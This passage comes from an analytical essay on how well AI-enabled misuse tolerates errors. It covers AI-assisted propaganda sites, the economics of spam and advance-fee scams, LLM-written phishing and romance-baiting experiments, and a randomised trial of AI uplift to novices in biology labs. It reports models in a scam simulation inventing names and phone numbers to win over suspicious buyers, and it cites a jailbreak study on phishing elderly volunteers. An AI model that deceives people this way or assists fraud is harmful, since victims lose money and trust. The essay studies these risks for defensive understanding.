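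These effects are large partly because the setting is favourable. In the follow-up's main experiments, paid participants had conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Since many influence operations publish posts and articles, the results from conversations probably overstate what those operations achieve per reader.

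### A Russian-linked website before and after AI

DC Weekly, the website that left GPT-3's notes in its articles, posed as an American news outlet and invented its journalists. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the site's switch to AI as a natural experiment. Until 20 September 2023, the operators mostly copied articles word for word from sites such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that date, they used an AI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media, often with a political slant. The dataset contained 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

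After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, and covered a wider range of topics. To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible with both sets.

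The baseline was copying, which takes very little effort and gives the propagandist professionally written text. Compared with copying, AI increased the quantity and variety of text but not its persuasiveness. The researchers can't rule out that something else changed at the site in the same month, and twenty articles are too few to rule out a modest loss of quality.

Most of these articles, however, didn't need to persuade anyone. The researchers thought they served as a backdrop, to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper when it ran a planted story. The operators planted more than a dozen such stories, all fictional and carefully made. One claimed that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media posts or users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The AI did the part of the work that best tolerates errors,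 since a dull or slightly wrong article about crime still fills the page.

Even the planted stories may not have to convince people. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, from the same team, explain a newer study. They followed 11 false stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, which the Russian campaign Storm-1516 spread between 2023 and 2025. Each story contained a word that had rarely appeared alongside Zelenskyy's name before, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts it set off. In the week after it appeared, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of all X posts about Zelenskyy.

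That count includes any post with the right words, so a post mocking the story counts as much as one from someone who believes it. Linvill thinks the campaign aims to change what people talk about, and a furious rebuttal serves that aim nearly as well as an endorsement. The study measures how planted stories spread and doesn't isolate what AI contributed to them, but it shows that a story can be far from the truth and still serve the campaign's aim.

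### How many people the operations reach

Propagandists look less successful in AI companies' own reports. OpenAI and Anthropic often grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (activity on one platform that doesn't spread) to Category Six. Category Two operations are active on several platforms but don't spread to real communities. Category Three operations are also on several platforms, but there is some sign that real audiences have picked up the material.

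OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons against US trade policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which people in Russia promoted with posts generated by ChatGPT. The table lists these with three of Anthropic's cases.

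| Operation | What AI produced | Audience that investigators found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on US trade policy (OpenAI) | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement with most posts | One |
| Fake think tank (OpenAI) | Promotional posts and replies | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of several Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic) | Rewritten news, false dossiers, and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two |
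| Fake news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels; no evidence of a wider audience | Three |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media (Anthropic) | Articles, captions and scripts | From about 2,000 views for one Telegram post to text that went out on air | Not given |

The categories aren't fully comparable. OpenAI's description of Category Three calls for a wider audience, but Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three without evidence of one. Anthropic linked the operation aimed at Malaysia to a company in Istanbul. The software behind that operation recorded millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify the count, and the software existed partly to create artificial views.

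The Russian state media workers didn't have this trouble finding an audience, because their employers already had one. Two years earlier, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had said that AI gives propagandists more volume and better translations but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Russia's Internet Research Agency had already reached a large audience without language models, which supports his view. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the agency employed 400 people around the 2016 US election, published almost 1,000 items a week and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Researchers still disagree about what difference it made.

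Volume doesn't guarantee readers. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) examines Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation that targeted the US midterms and other elections. In three days that October, more than 1,000 fake accounts produced an estimated 150,000 reposts of the operation's messages, but the messages drew little authentic engagement. X soon suspended many of the accounts, which was probably a small loss because the operators had created most of them in bulk a few days before. The sender loses almost nothing when a post is ignored, and the next post can still succeed.

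The companies can describe only the operations they caught, and Anthropic says it chose notable rather than typical cases, so these reports don't prove that AI propaganda fails. An operation that used a freely downloadable model, or that nobody noticed, wouldn't appear in them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Errors in the text probably aren't what limits these operations, because most of the text reaches too few people for its errors to matter.

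### Errors that give an operation away

A failed message does little damage to a propaganda operation only if it doesn't expose the operation's other messages. Researchers learned from DC Weekly's leftover notes which company's model the operators were using, when they had adopted it, and what political slant they had asked for. One note described the article's tone as cynical towards NATO and the US government. A reader who sees that note has reason to distrust every other article on the site.

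Suppose that each of the bot's posts has an independent 1% chance of being incoherent, and that any incoherent post exposes the whole network of accounts. The network then has a 37% chance of avoiding exposure through its first hundred posts and almost no chance of doing so through a thousand. Under these assumptions, every post must be coherent for the network to stay hidden, so OpenAI's argument for a human filter is correct. In practice, a single odd post rarely has such consequences, but the risk grows with the number of posts that investigators can link together.

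The fake Burke Institute made plenty of mistakes that an investigator could use. One article called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies, including one on migration policy attributed to an Australian professor of food science. Fortune (2026) found that some of the institute's listed experts had died before it was founded.

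A web search would have turned up several of these errors, yet the site had been publishing for about ten months when OpenAI reported on it. Few people saw the posts, so few may have checked. According to OpenAI, the articles didn't come from ChatGPT. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts, mostly in English, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Better models make language slips rarer, so these slips may become less useful for catching foreign operations. However, the operators' use of ChatGPT led OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

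How much exposure hurts a propaganda operation depends on who runs it. After the BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the people running it quickly set up similar sites. Doppelgänger has returned despite US and European sanctions and the seizure of its web domains. Linvill says that Storm-1516 was still planting new stories in late 2026. A government that can pay for new websites treats replacing exposed ones as a routine expense, but exposure would end the scheme of someone posing as a hundred residents in front of one town council.

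Propaganda tolerates errors least when it has to convince someone whose job is to check it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, reports that Storm-1516 supports its stories with forged documents. A forged contract that people glance at on their phones only has to look like a contract. If the forger wants a court or a newspaper to accept it, somebody will compare its details with records, and one wrong detail may be enough to discredit it. A language model can easily produce a plausible date or name, but to pass this check, the date or name has to match the real one.

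False attributions can also persuade readers who don't check them. Anthropic found Iranian operators attributing false claims to American research institutions, including RAND and Brookings. Staff at either institution could quickly disown a claim, but someone reading it in a sympathetic channel is unlikely to ask them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that worked through false-front journalists and a think tank. A fake journalist can publish on a fake website without outside review, but to appear in a real newspaper they have to satisfy an editor, who may ask for sources and call them.

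## Spam and fraud: how cheap attempts make up for failures

A spammer earns nothing until somebody pays, whereas a propagandist can benefit almost as much from an angry reply as from an endorsement. To measure how few people buy from spam, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for an online pharmacy. They changed the links in some of the emails to lead to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website, and counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page. Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails produced 28 sales, or about one for every 12 million emails.

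Those sales would have brought in $2,731.88, about $8 per million emails. Paper advertising gets a far higher response rate, about 2%, but costs at least $250 per thousand items. At the time, sending a million spam emails through someone else's network cost a little under $80, so a spammer paying that would have lost money. Since the spam kept coming, the researchers guessed that Storm's operators also ran the pharmacy campaign and paid for little beyond their own programmers. The study covered only about 1.5% of the network, and the researchers estimated that the whole campaign took in around $9,500 per active day. They warned strongly against using their conversion rate in other contexts.

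If an AI model had garbled one in ten of these emails, as with the choir's leaflets, the spammer would have to send about 39 million more to get back to 28 sales. Sending them would cost Storm's owners almost nothing, but a spammer paying the retail price would spend about $3,000, which is more than all the sales brought in.

The profit margin therefore affects how well spam tolerates errors. If costs take up half of a spammer's revenue, losing a tenth of the revenue removes a fifth of the profit. If costs take up 95%, the same loss wipes out the profit. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the pharmacy's margin was thin enough to make the spammers sensitive to details and vulnerable to new defences.

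### Why a scammer might make implausible claims

In an advance-fee scam, a stranger promises the victim a fortune and asks for money to release it. Sending the first email is nearly free, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this demand on time to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria, even though most people recognise a tale of Nigerian millions as a scam. In one online collection, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned another West African country.

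Herley's explanation is that the scammer wants most people to ignore the email. Someone who replies, takes up hours of the scammer's time and then backs out is a false positive, meaning a target who costs effort and yields nothing. Let *d* be the share of repliers who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from one of them, and *C* the cost of a conversation with someone who won't pay. Corresponding with everyone who replies is profitable only if

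*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose each victim pays $1,000 and each conversation costs $20 in labour, so the scammer needs more than 2% of repliers to pay to make a profit. A plausible email attracts 1,000 replies, and 10 of those people pay. An implausible one attracts 100 replies, and 6 pay. The table gives the scammer's profit at $20 and at 10 cents per conversation.

| | Share of repliers who pay | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at 10 cents per conversation |
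|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible email | 1% | −$10,000 | $9,900 |
| Implausible email | 6% | $4,000 | $5,990 |

At $20, the implausible email is better for the scammer. It loses four of the ten victims but screens out about 900 people who would have wasted the scammer's time.

The same reasoning applies to a scammer who can choose whom to approach but judges people imperfectly. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer shown a random potential victim and a random non-victim can tell which is which 90% of the time. If one person in ten is a potential victim and a success gains nine times what a failure costs, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of the potential victims. If only one in 10,000 is a potential victim, the scammer does best to pursue just 0.6% of them, even when a success gains 20 times what a failure costs. Trying to reach the rest would reduce profit, because the scammer would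 also approach too many people who would never pay.

Only some errors help scammers. An implausible story helps because it puts off a larger share of the people who wouldn't pay than of those who would. A model that garbles a tenth of the emails at random puts off the same share of both groups, so in the example it lowers the profit from $4,000 to $3,600.

Herley also had no data on which emails make money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls this perhaps the weakest point of the argument and offers another explanation: beginners with little money may be copying a cheap format that used to work, mostly without success. Counting how many emails mention Nigeria can't show which explanation is right. The arithmetic of false positives holds either way, but we don't know whether it is why scammers say they are from Nigeria.

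### When conversations become cheap

At 10 cents per conversation, the scammer in the example breaks even if one replier in 10,000 pays, and the plausible email becomes the better choice. Mass email was already cheap, but in most scams a human took over once the victim responded. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) anticipated that a language model might continue the conversation instead. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied Herley's argument to chatbots. They expected subtle, flexible AI scams to catch many more victims than a story about a king's fortune could. They also thought that a model's tendency to make things up confidently would help, because a scammer needs an answer to whatever the victim says, true or not.

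*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether current models would hold such conversations and what they would cost. Ten models each played the seller in 120 chats about free garden furniture, a common scam in which the buyer pays for a delivery that never comes. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 chats (61%). Running both sides of all the chats cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per chat. By Herley's formula, a scammer requesting $35, the smaller of the two advance payments allowed in the test, would cover the cost of the models if about one buyer in 2,300 paid.

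That figure leaves out the cost of marketplace accounts and of moving the money. The 61% is also weak evidence about human victims, as Squire stresses, because the buyers were AI models too. Each model played both roles, and the buyers' instructions made them want the furniture.

Few of the failures came from mistakes by the seller. In 384 of the 463 chats without an advance payment, the seller refused to take part, warned the buyer or agreed to be paid on delivery. Only five chats kept repeating without progress or ran out of turns. Squire concludes that the models' willingness limits this scam more than their ability does.

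The most suspicious type of simulated buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, and paid in only 21% of the chats in which the seller played along. Some sellers overcame this suspicion by inventing a name or phone number. The simulated buyers couldn't call the number, but a real buyer could, and might quickly discover the lie.

Long conversations still take many scammers time or money. *Victim as a Service* (2025) found that some Nigerian scammers use code words early in a chat to recognise other fraudsters and avoid wasting time on them. Members of criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia said in interviews in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers were cheaper than AI models. Squire's chats usually ended within a few turns, whereas these syndicates' scams last for weeks, so their costs aren't directly comparable.

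Cheaper conversations would also weaken Herley's proposed defence of flooding scammers with false positives. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates an AI system that posed as a victim to real scammers for five months to waste their time and collect details such as their bank account numbers. The account details are useful whatever the scammer's costs, but wasting a conversation does much less harm to a scammer who pays 2 cents for it than to one who pays $20.

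### Experiments with phishing emails

Phishers send messages that seem to come from a trustworthy sender to get people to click a link or give away information. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, attackers used to have to choose between sending everyone the same cheap, ineffective message and writing effective ones for individual targets at great expense.

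AI may let scammers send phishing emails as effective as a human expert's without the expense. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 101 people, divided into four groups. An ordinary phishing email got 12% of its recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. The paper calculates that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

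With about 25 people per group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could easily be anywhere from 35% to 73%. The study therefore shows that the AI emails beat the ordinary one, but not that they equal expert work. According to Heiding and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored one to each person. The participants, mostly from universities, had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click.

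The AI researched each participant before writing, and 4% of its profiles were inaccurate. Even if all of those people had ignored their emails, the attacker would have lost only about one click in 25. The extra two percentage points from human help were less than one person in a group of 25, so this experiment gives a mass phisher no clear reason to pay for corrections.

Older people clicked much less often in a second experiment. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. About 96% of the emails failed, but 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on at least one. The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't measure uplift. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious.

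The gap between 54% and 11% shows how much a click rate depends on the recipients and the setting. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports that earlier findings on the persuasiveness of AI phishing are mixed. A click also only begins a fraud or a network intrusion, and the later steps may tolerate fewer errors.

Filters can stop many of these messages before anyone reads them. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, examine 381 emails, and it caught 97.25% of the phishing attempts without a false alarm. If a filter did this well in practice, a phisher would have to send about 36 times as many emails to reach the same number of people, which would make phishing unprofitable for anyone with a thin margin. However, only 18 of the emails were legitimate, too few to show how often such a filter would block ordinary mail.

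### A week of conversation with an AI

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts a victim for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could build the necessary trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

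The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than experienced scammers. Volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas many real targets would have stopped replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

A scam can still work after the victim notices an error, if the victim forgives it. The AI forgot one participant's name and introduced itself again to someone it already knew, but participants accepted its simple excuses about being forgetful. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked it out. They may have noticed oddities during the week and explained them away, as many real scam victims do.

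Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, but none described an operation that had automated the whole scam.

The syndicates leave the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, to their most skilled staff. This matches Kremer's model, which puts the most skilled workers at the end of the chain. The insiders said that a mistake at this point could waste weeks of work, and that the stage was too critical to automate. Errors such as a forgotten name are much easier to recover from earlier, while the scammer is still building trust.

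### Losses that victims link to AI

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, referred to AI. The FBI's complaint centre received 1,008,597 complaints that year, with losses of $20.877 billion, so those referring to AI made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

The AI figure covers complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it depends largely on whether victims knew or suspected that the scammer had used AI. Someone who spent a month writing to a chatbot without realising it would have no reason to mention AI. The FBI acknowledges that the figure may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some victims may also suspect AI where a human did all the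 work. The FBI's examples of AI use in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) include cloned voices, false identity documents and fake videos, so the count covers more than text.

The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million lost, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative. The figures also have no baseline, so they don't measure how much AI helped the scammers.

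Trends over time have a similar weakness. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam messages posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the target to reply. ChatGPT and similar tools became widely available in the same period, but the timing alone can't show that they caused the rise.

### Impersonating a colleague for one large payment

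Some frauds depend on a single target. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as someone the victim deals with at work, such as a manager or supplier, and asks for a payment. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, lists $3 billion in losses from this fraud in 2025, second only to investment scams. IC3 doesn't say how much of that involved AI, and none of the experiments above tested impersonation of someone the target knew.

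The romance-baiting experiment suggests why errors matter more when a fraudster impersonates someone the victim knows. The volunteers forgave their partner's lapses, perhaps partly because they had never met the person and had nothing to compare the messages with. A supposed colleague who forgets the name of a longtime coworker arouses suspicion, and one phone call to the real colleague ends the attempt.

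Suppose a fraud takes ten messages, and each has an independent 2% chance of containing a slip that makes the target check. The fraudster gets through all ten messages 82% of the time. If the chance of a slip is 10%, that falls to 35%. A target who catches the fraud will probably warn the rest of the company, so a second attempt is less likely to work.

The fraudster can compensate by checking the AI's work. Correcting every pharmacy advertisement by hand would cost far more than the sales bring in, but a few hours of editing are worthwhile when a single payment may be $100,000. But editing helps only with errors the fraudster can recognise. If the model mentions a meeting that never took place, the fraudster, as an outsider, may not notice the mistake that the target would spot immediately.

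A fraudster who will take money from any company can try another when an attempt fails, as in frauds that begin with a mass mailing. A failure at one company does not necessarily alert the next. If each attempt costs $1,000 and a success brings a net gain of $100,000, then by Herley's formula the fraudster breaks even when about 1% of attempts succeed.

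## Biological weapons: how unnoticed mistakes stop an attempt

Someone trying to make a biological weapon can make far fewer attempts than a fraudster, who can move on to another company after failing with one. Each attempt requires a long series of steps and can take weeks or months, and an early mistake may go unnoticed until the end. Trained people catch some of these mistakes in time. Researchers disagree about how far someone without that training could get by using an AI model.

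### Why mistakes are costly in laboratory work

Suppose a beginner's loaf of bread comes out flat. The yeast may have been dead, the water too hot, the kitchen too cold or the rising time too short, and the loaf looks much the same in every case. If there is only one cause and all four are equally likely, finding it by changing one thing at a time takes an average of two and a half more loaves. A baker can do that in a weekend, but if each loaf took two weeks, finding the cause would take five weeks on average.

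Two simultaneous mistakes are much harder to find, because correcting either one alone still gives a flat loaf. The baker may then rule out both real causes and start looking for others. An experienced baker might have noticed the trouble from the feel of the dough. This is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill and judgment that is hard to write down or teach through text.

Laboratory biology has the same difficulty, with longer waits and less obvious results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, describes routine work with biological samples as involving failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. People in a laboratory are often like the clock builder who learned of mistakes only when the finished clock failed to run.

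AI models can help with the diagnosis, but they are much better at reading past results than at deciding what to do about them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw the records up to the decision and had to choose a next step, which the researchers graded against what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria.

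The agents often had the knowledge they needed, since a one-sentence hint was enough to bring it out. An expert can supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a beginner usually doesn't know which detail matters. The score may be somewhat harsh, since a laboratory's own decision isn't always the only sensible one. Each agent also had only one run per task.

### People who need the help can't judge it

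Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, has conducted oral histories of cold-war biological weapons programmes. *Bio hazards* (2026), a magazine article about AI and bioterrorism, summarises her view as the paradox that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that users without enough knowledge of the field can't evaluate AI's step-by-step instructions or its help when something goes wrong. She is responding to some analysts who think this help can replace tacit knowledge. AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Even perfect instructions wouldn't give the user laboratory skills, or the expertise to adapt the work to local equipment and conditions. Experts can interpret the advice better,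 but they still have to test it in the laboratory.

Her main historical example is the Soviet programme. A Russian institute designed two weapons and sent samples and extensive protocols to the facilities that were to produce them. The staff there couldn't produce either weapon until the designers came to help. At one facility, in Kazakhstan, achieving production took five years. The designers filled knowledge gaps by working alongside the local staff, but adapting the protocol to the site took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original weapon.

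Those Soviet facilities struggled even with a state's resources and instructions from the people who had designed the weapons. This is some evidence that an untrained person with a chatbot would probably fail, but the comparison is limited because the facilities were setting up production for a state arsenal, and a small group might settle for much less.

Better models would weaken only one of the argument's two claims. Beginners' inability to notice errors matters less if models make fewer errors, as it did for the clock builder. The other claim is that correct instructions aren't enough. If that is true, most beginners would be unable to do the work even with a model that made no errors.

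The paradox is also slightly overstated, because a beginner can notice that an experiment failed, compare a model's answer with a textbook or ask a second model. But these checks help only when they point to the mistake, and a failed experiment often doesn't. Experts can miss mistakes too. According to *Bio hazards*, Anthropic found that PhD-level experts wrote better plans with its models than with the internet alone, yet every plan contained errors that would have made it fail.

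### A trial with 153 novices

The best test of these claims so far is a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks for eight weeks. The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials and were not directly connected to one another. The researchers defined the middle three tasks as the core of the work.

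Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that developers normally use to catch dangerous requests. The other 76 people had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models. They received goals but no instructions, and no training in the tasks or the equipment. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

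Very few people in either group completed the core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the first core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the first core task, among people with high attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The difference in overall completion could easily be due to chance. One more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to AI more than doubling them.

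The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do such a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. Because the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, it deserves less weight than a planned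 one, but it uses far more of the evidence than a count of the nine people who finished.

The AI group also got further before failing. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group. Depending on the task, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%. On the first core task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

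The one exception among the 22 steps was completing the second core task. More people in the AI group than in the internet group started that task and got through its earlier steps, but slightly fewer finished it. The AI group also submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was about as likely as the internet group to request the right ones. Requesting materials sooner is of little help if they are the wrong ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

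Participants seem to have noticed a problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But losing general confidence in a model doesn't help a user identify which of its answers are wrong. People who used the models heavily did no better on the first core task than those who used them lightly, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

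Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because beginners can't recognise incorrect or incomplete responses and don't know what to ask next. That would be Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's paradox in practice. It would also explain why models do so well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, where experts word the questions, but help novices much less. Another explanation, suggested by YouTube's popularity, is that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading.

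A real attempt could go better or worse than the trial. Luca Righetti, another of its senior authors, argues in a post for METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate what AI can do, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and outside developers may need months to build tools around a new model. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can sometimes diagnose a problem from a photograph. A motivated person could also continue past eight weeks.

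On the other hand, the participants had a legal, well-equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials. The researchers had simplified some tasks, and no one had to join the tasks into a single project. Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, five of them without AI, but they showed separate skills, and it doesn't follow that they could carry out a whole project. Righetti says that the success of any novices at all still deserves attention, which seems right.

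### Where one task went wrong

Many readers took the trial as evidence that novices fail because they lack hands-on skill. Nine months later, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, checked this explanation against the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the second core task, the one the AI group was slightly less likely to finish.

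Participants first had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them, which required no laboratory skill. A wrong choice made success impossible, however well they did the rest. In the AI group, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task, so it looked as though 44 people had chosen correctly and then failed in the laboratory.

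Many participants had requested several materials at once, and the original analysis counted a request as correct if it included the right ones. Some of these people then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked the notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong materials, four had used the right materials with the wrong method, and only 29 had made a choice that could have worked.

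| Among the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Made an apparently workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Failed after an unworkable choice | 4 | 31 |
| Failed after a workable choice | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

In the original analysis, 44 of the 48 failures seemed to happen during the hands-on work. In the reanalysis, 31 of the 48 people who failed had no chance of succeeding because of a choice they could have corrected on paper. The models frequently gave incorrect advice in the conversations, so their answers deserve part of the blame first placed on the participants' hands-on work.

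The 41% is an upper estimate of how often the AI group could manage the hands-on part. It comes from the 29 people who had chosen workable materials. The other 31 might have done worse even with the right materials, because people who ask good questions and spot bad answers may also be more careful in the laboratory. Counting only each person's last attempt could also raise the figure. If someone used the right materials, failed through clumsy handling, and then switched to the wrong ones, the reanalysis would count them among those who had chosen badly and leave out their earlier hands-on failure.

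Better advice could have roughly doubled the number of successes at best. If the 31 had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, as the others did, there would have been about 13 more successes, or 25 in all, and 35 of the 60 would still have failed. If they had succeeded half as often, there would have been about six more. Hands-on work was still a serious obstacle, though a smaller one than the original count implied.

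By the rough measure of error tolerance, the AI group achieved about half of the successes possible with correct choices (12 out of at most 25), whereas GPT-3's propaganda kept about 90% of its effect. Each task is also only one step in a chain. If three independent tasks each achieved half of their potential successes, the whole chain would achieve an eighth of its potential successes.

Participants had unlimited attempts at this task. They could submit samples every day and get test results within 24 hours, which is unusually fast for laboratory work. The results could show them that their product was wrong, but 31 people were still making an unworkable choice when they gave up or ran out of time. Some may have thought their handling was at fault and repeated the work more carefully with the same wrong materials, which could not correct a mistake in the plan.

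The researchers chose this decision for the reanalysis partly because they expected models to be good at it and could check the outcome in the notebooks, so it may not be typical of the other tasks. Some people may also have chosen wrongly because they asked vague questions or ignored good advice, rather than because the model misled them. The count covers only people with AI, so we can't tell from it whether models misled them more often than web searches misled the internet group.

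This explanation is less reassuring than one based on a lack of hands-on skill, because developers can correct a model's mistakes much faster than a novice can gain years of experience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. The newer models may therefore be more useful to people who don't know what to ask. Torres has also said that newer models seem less likely to invent the kind of plausible but wrong answers that misled participants.

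Better answers to written questions don't yet mean more successes in a laboratory. Only another trial can measure that, and Active Site scheduled one for later in 2026. Its earlier trial is still good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but by December 2026 it is weak evidence about the best models available.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

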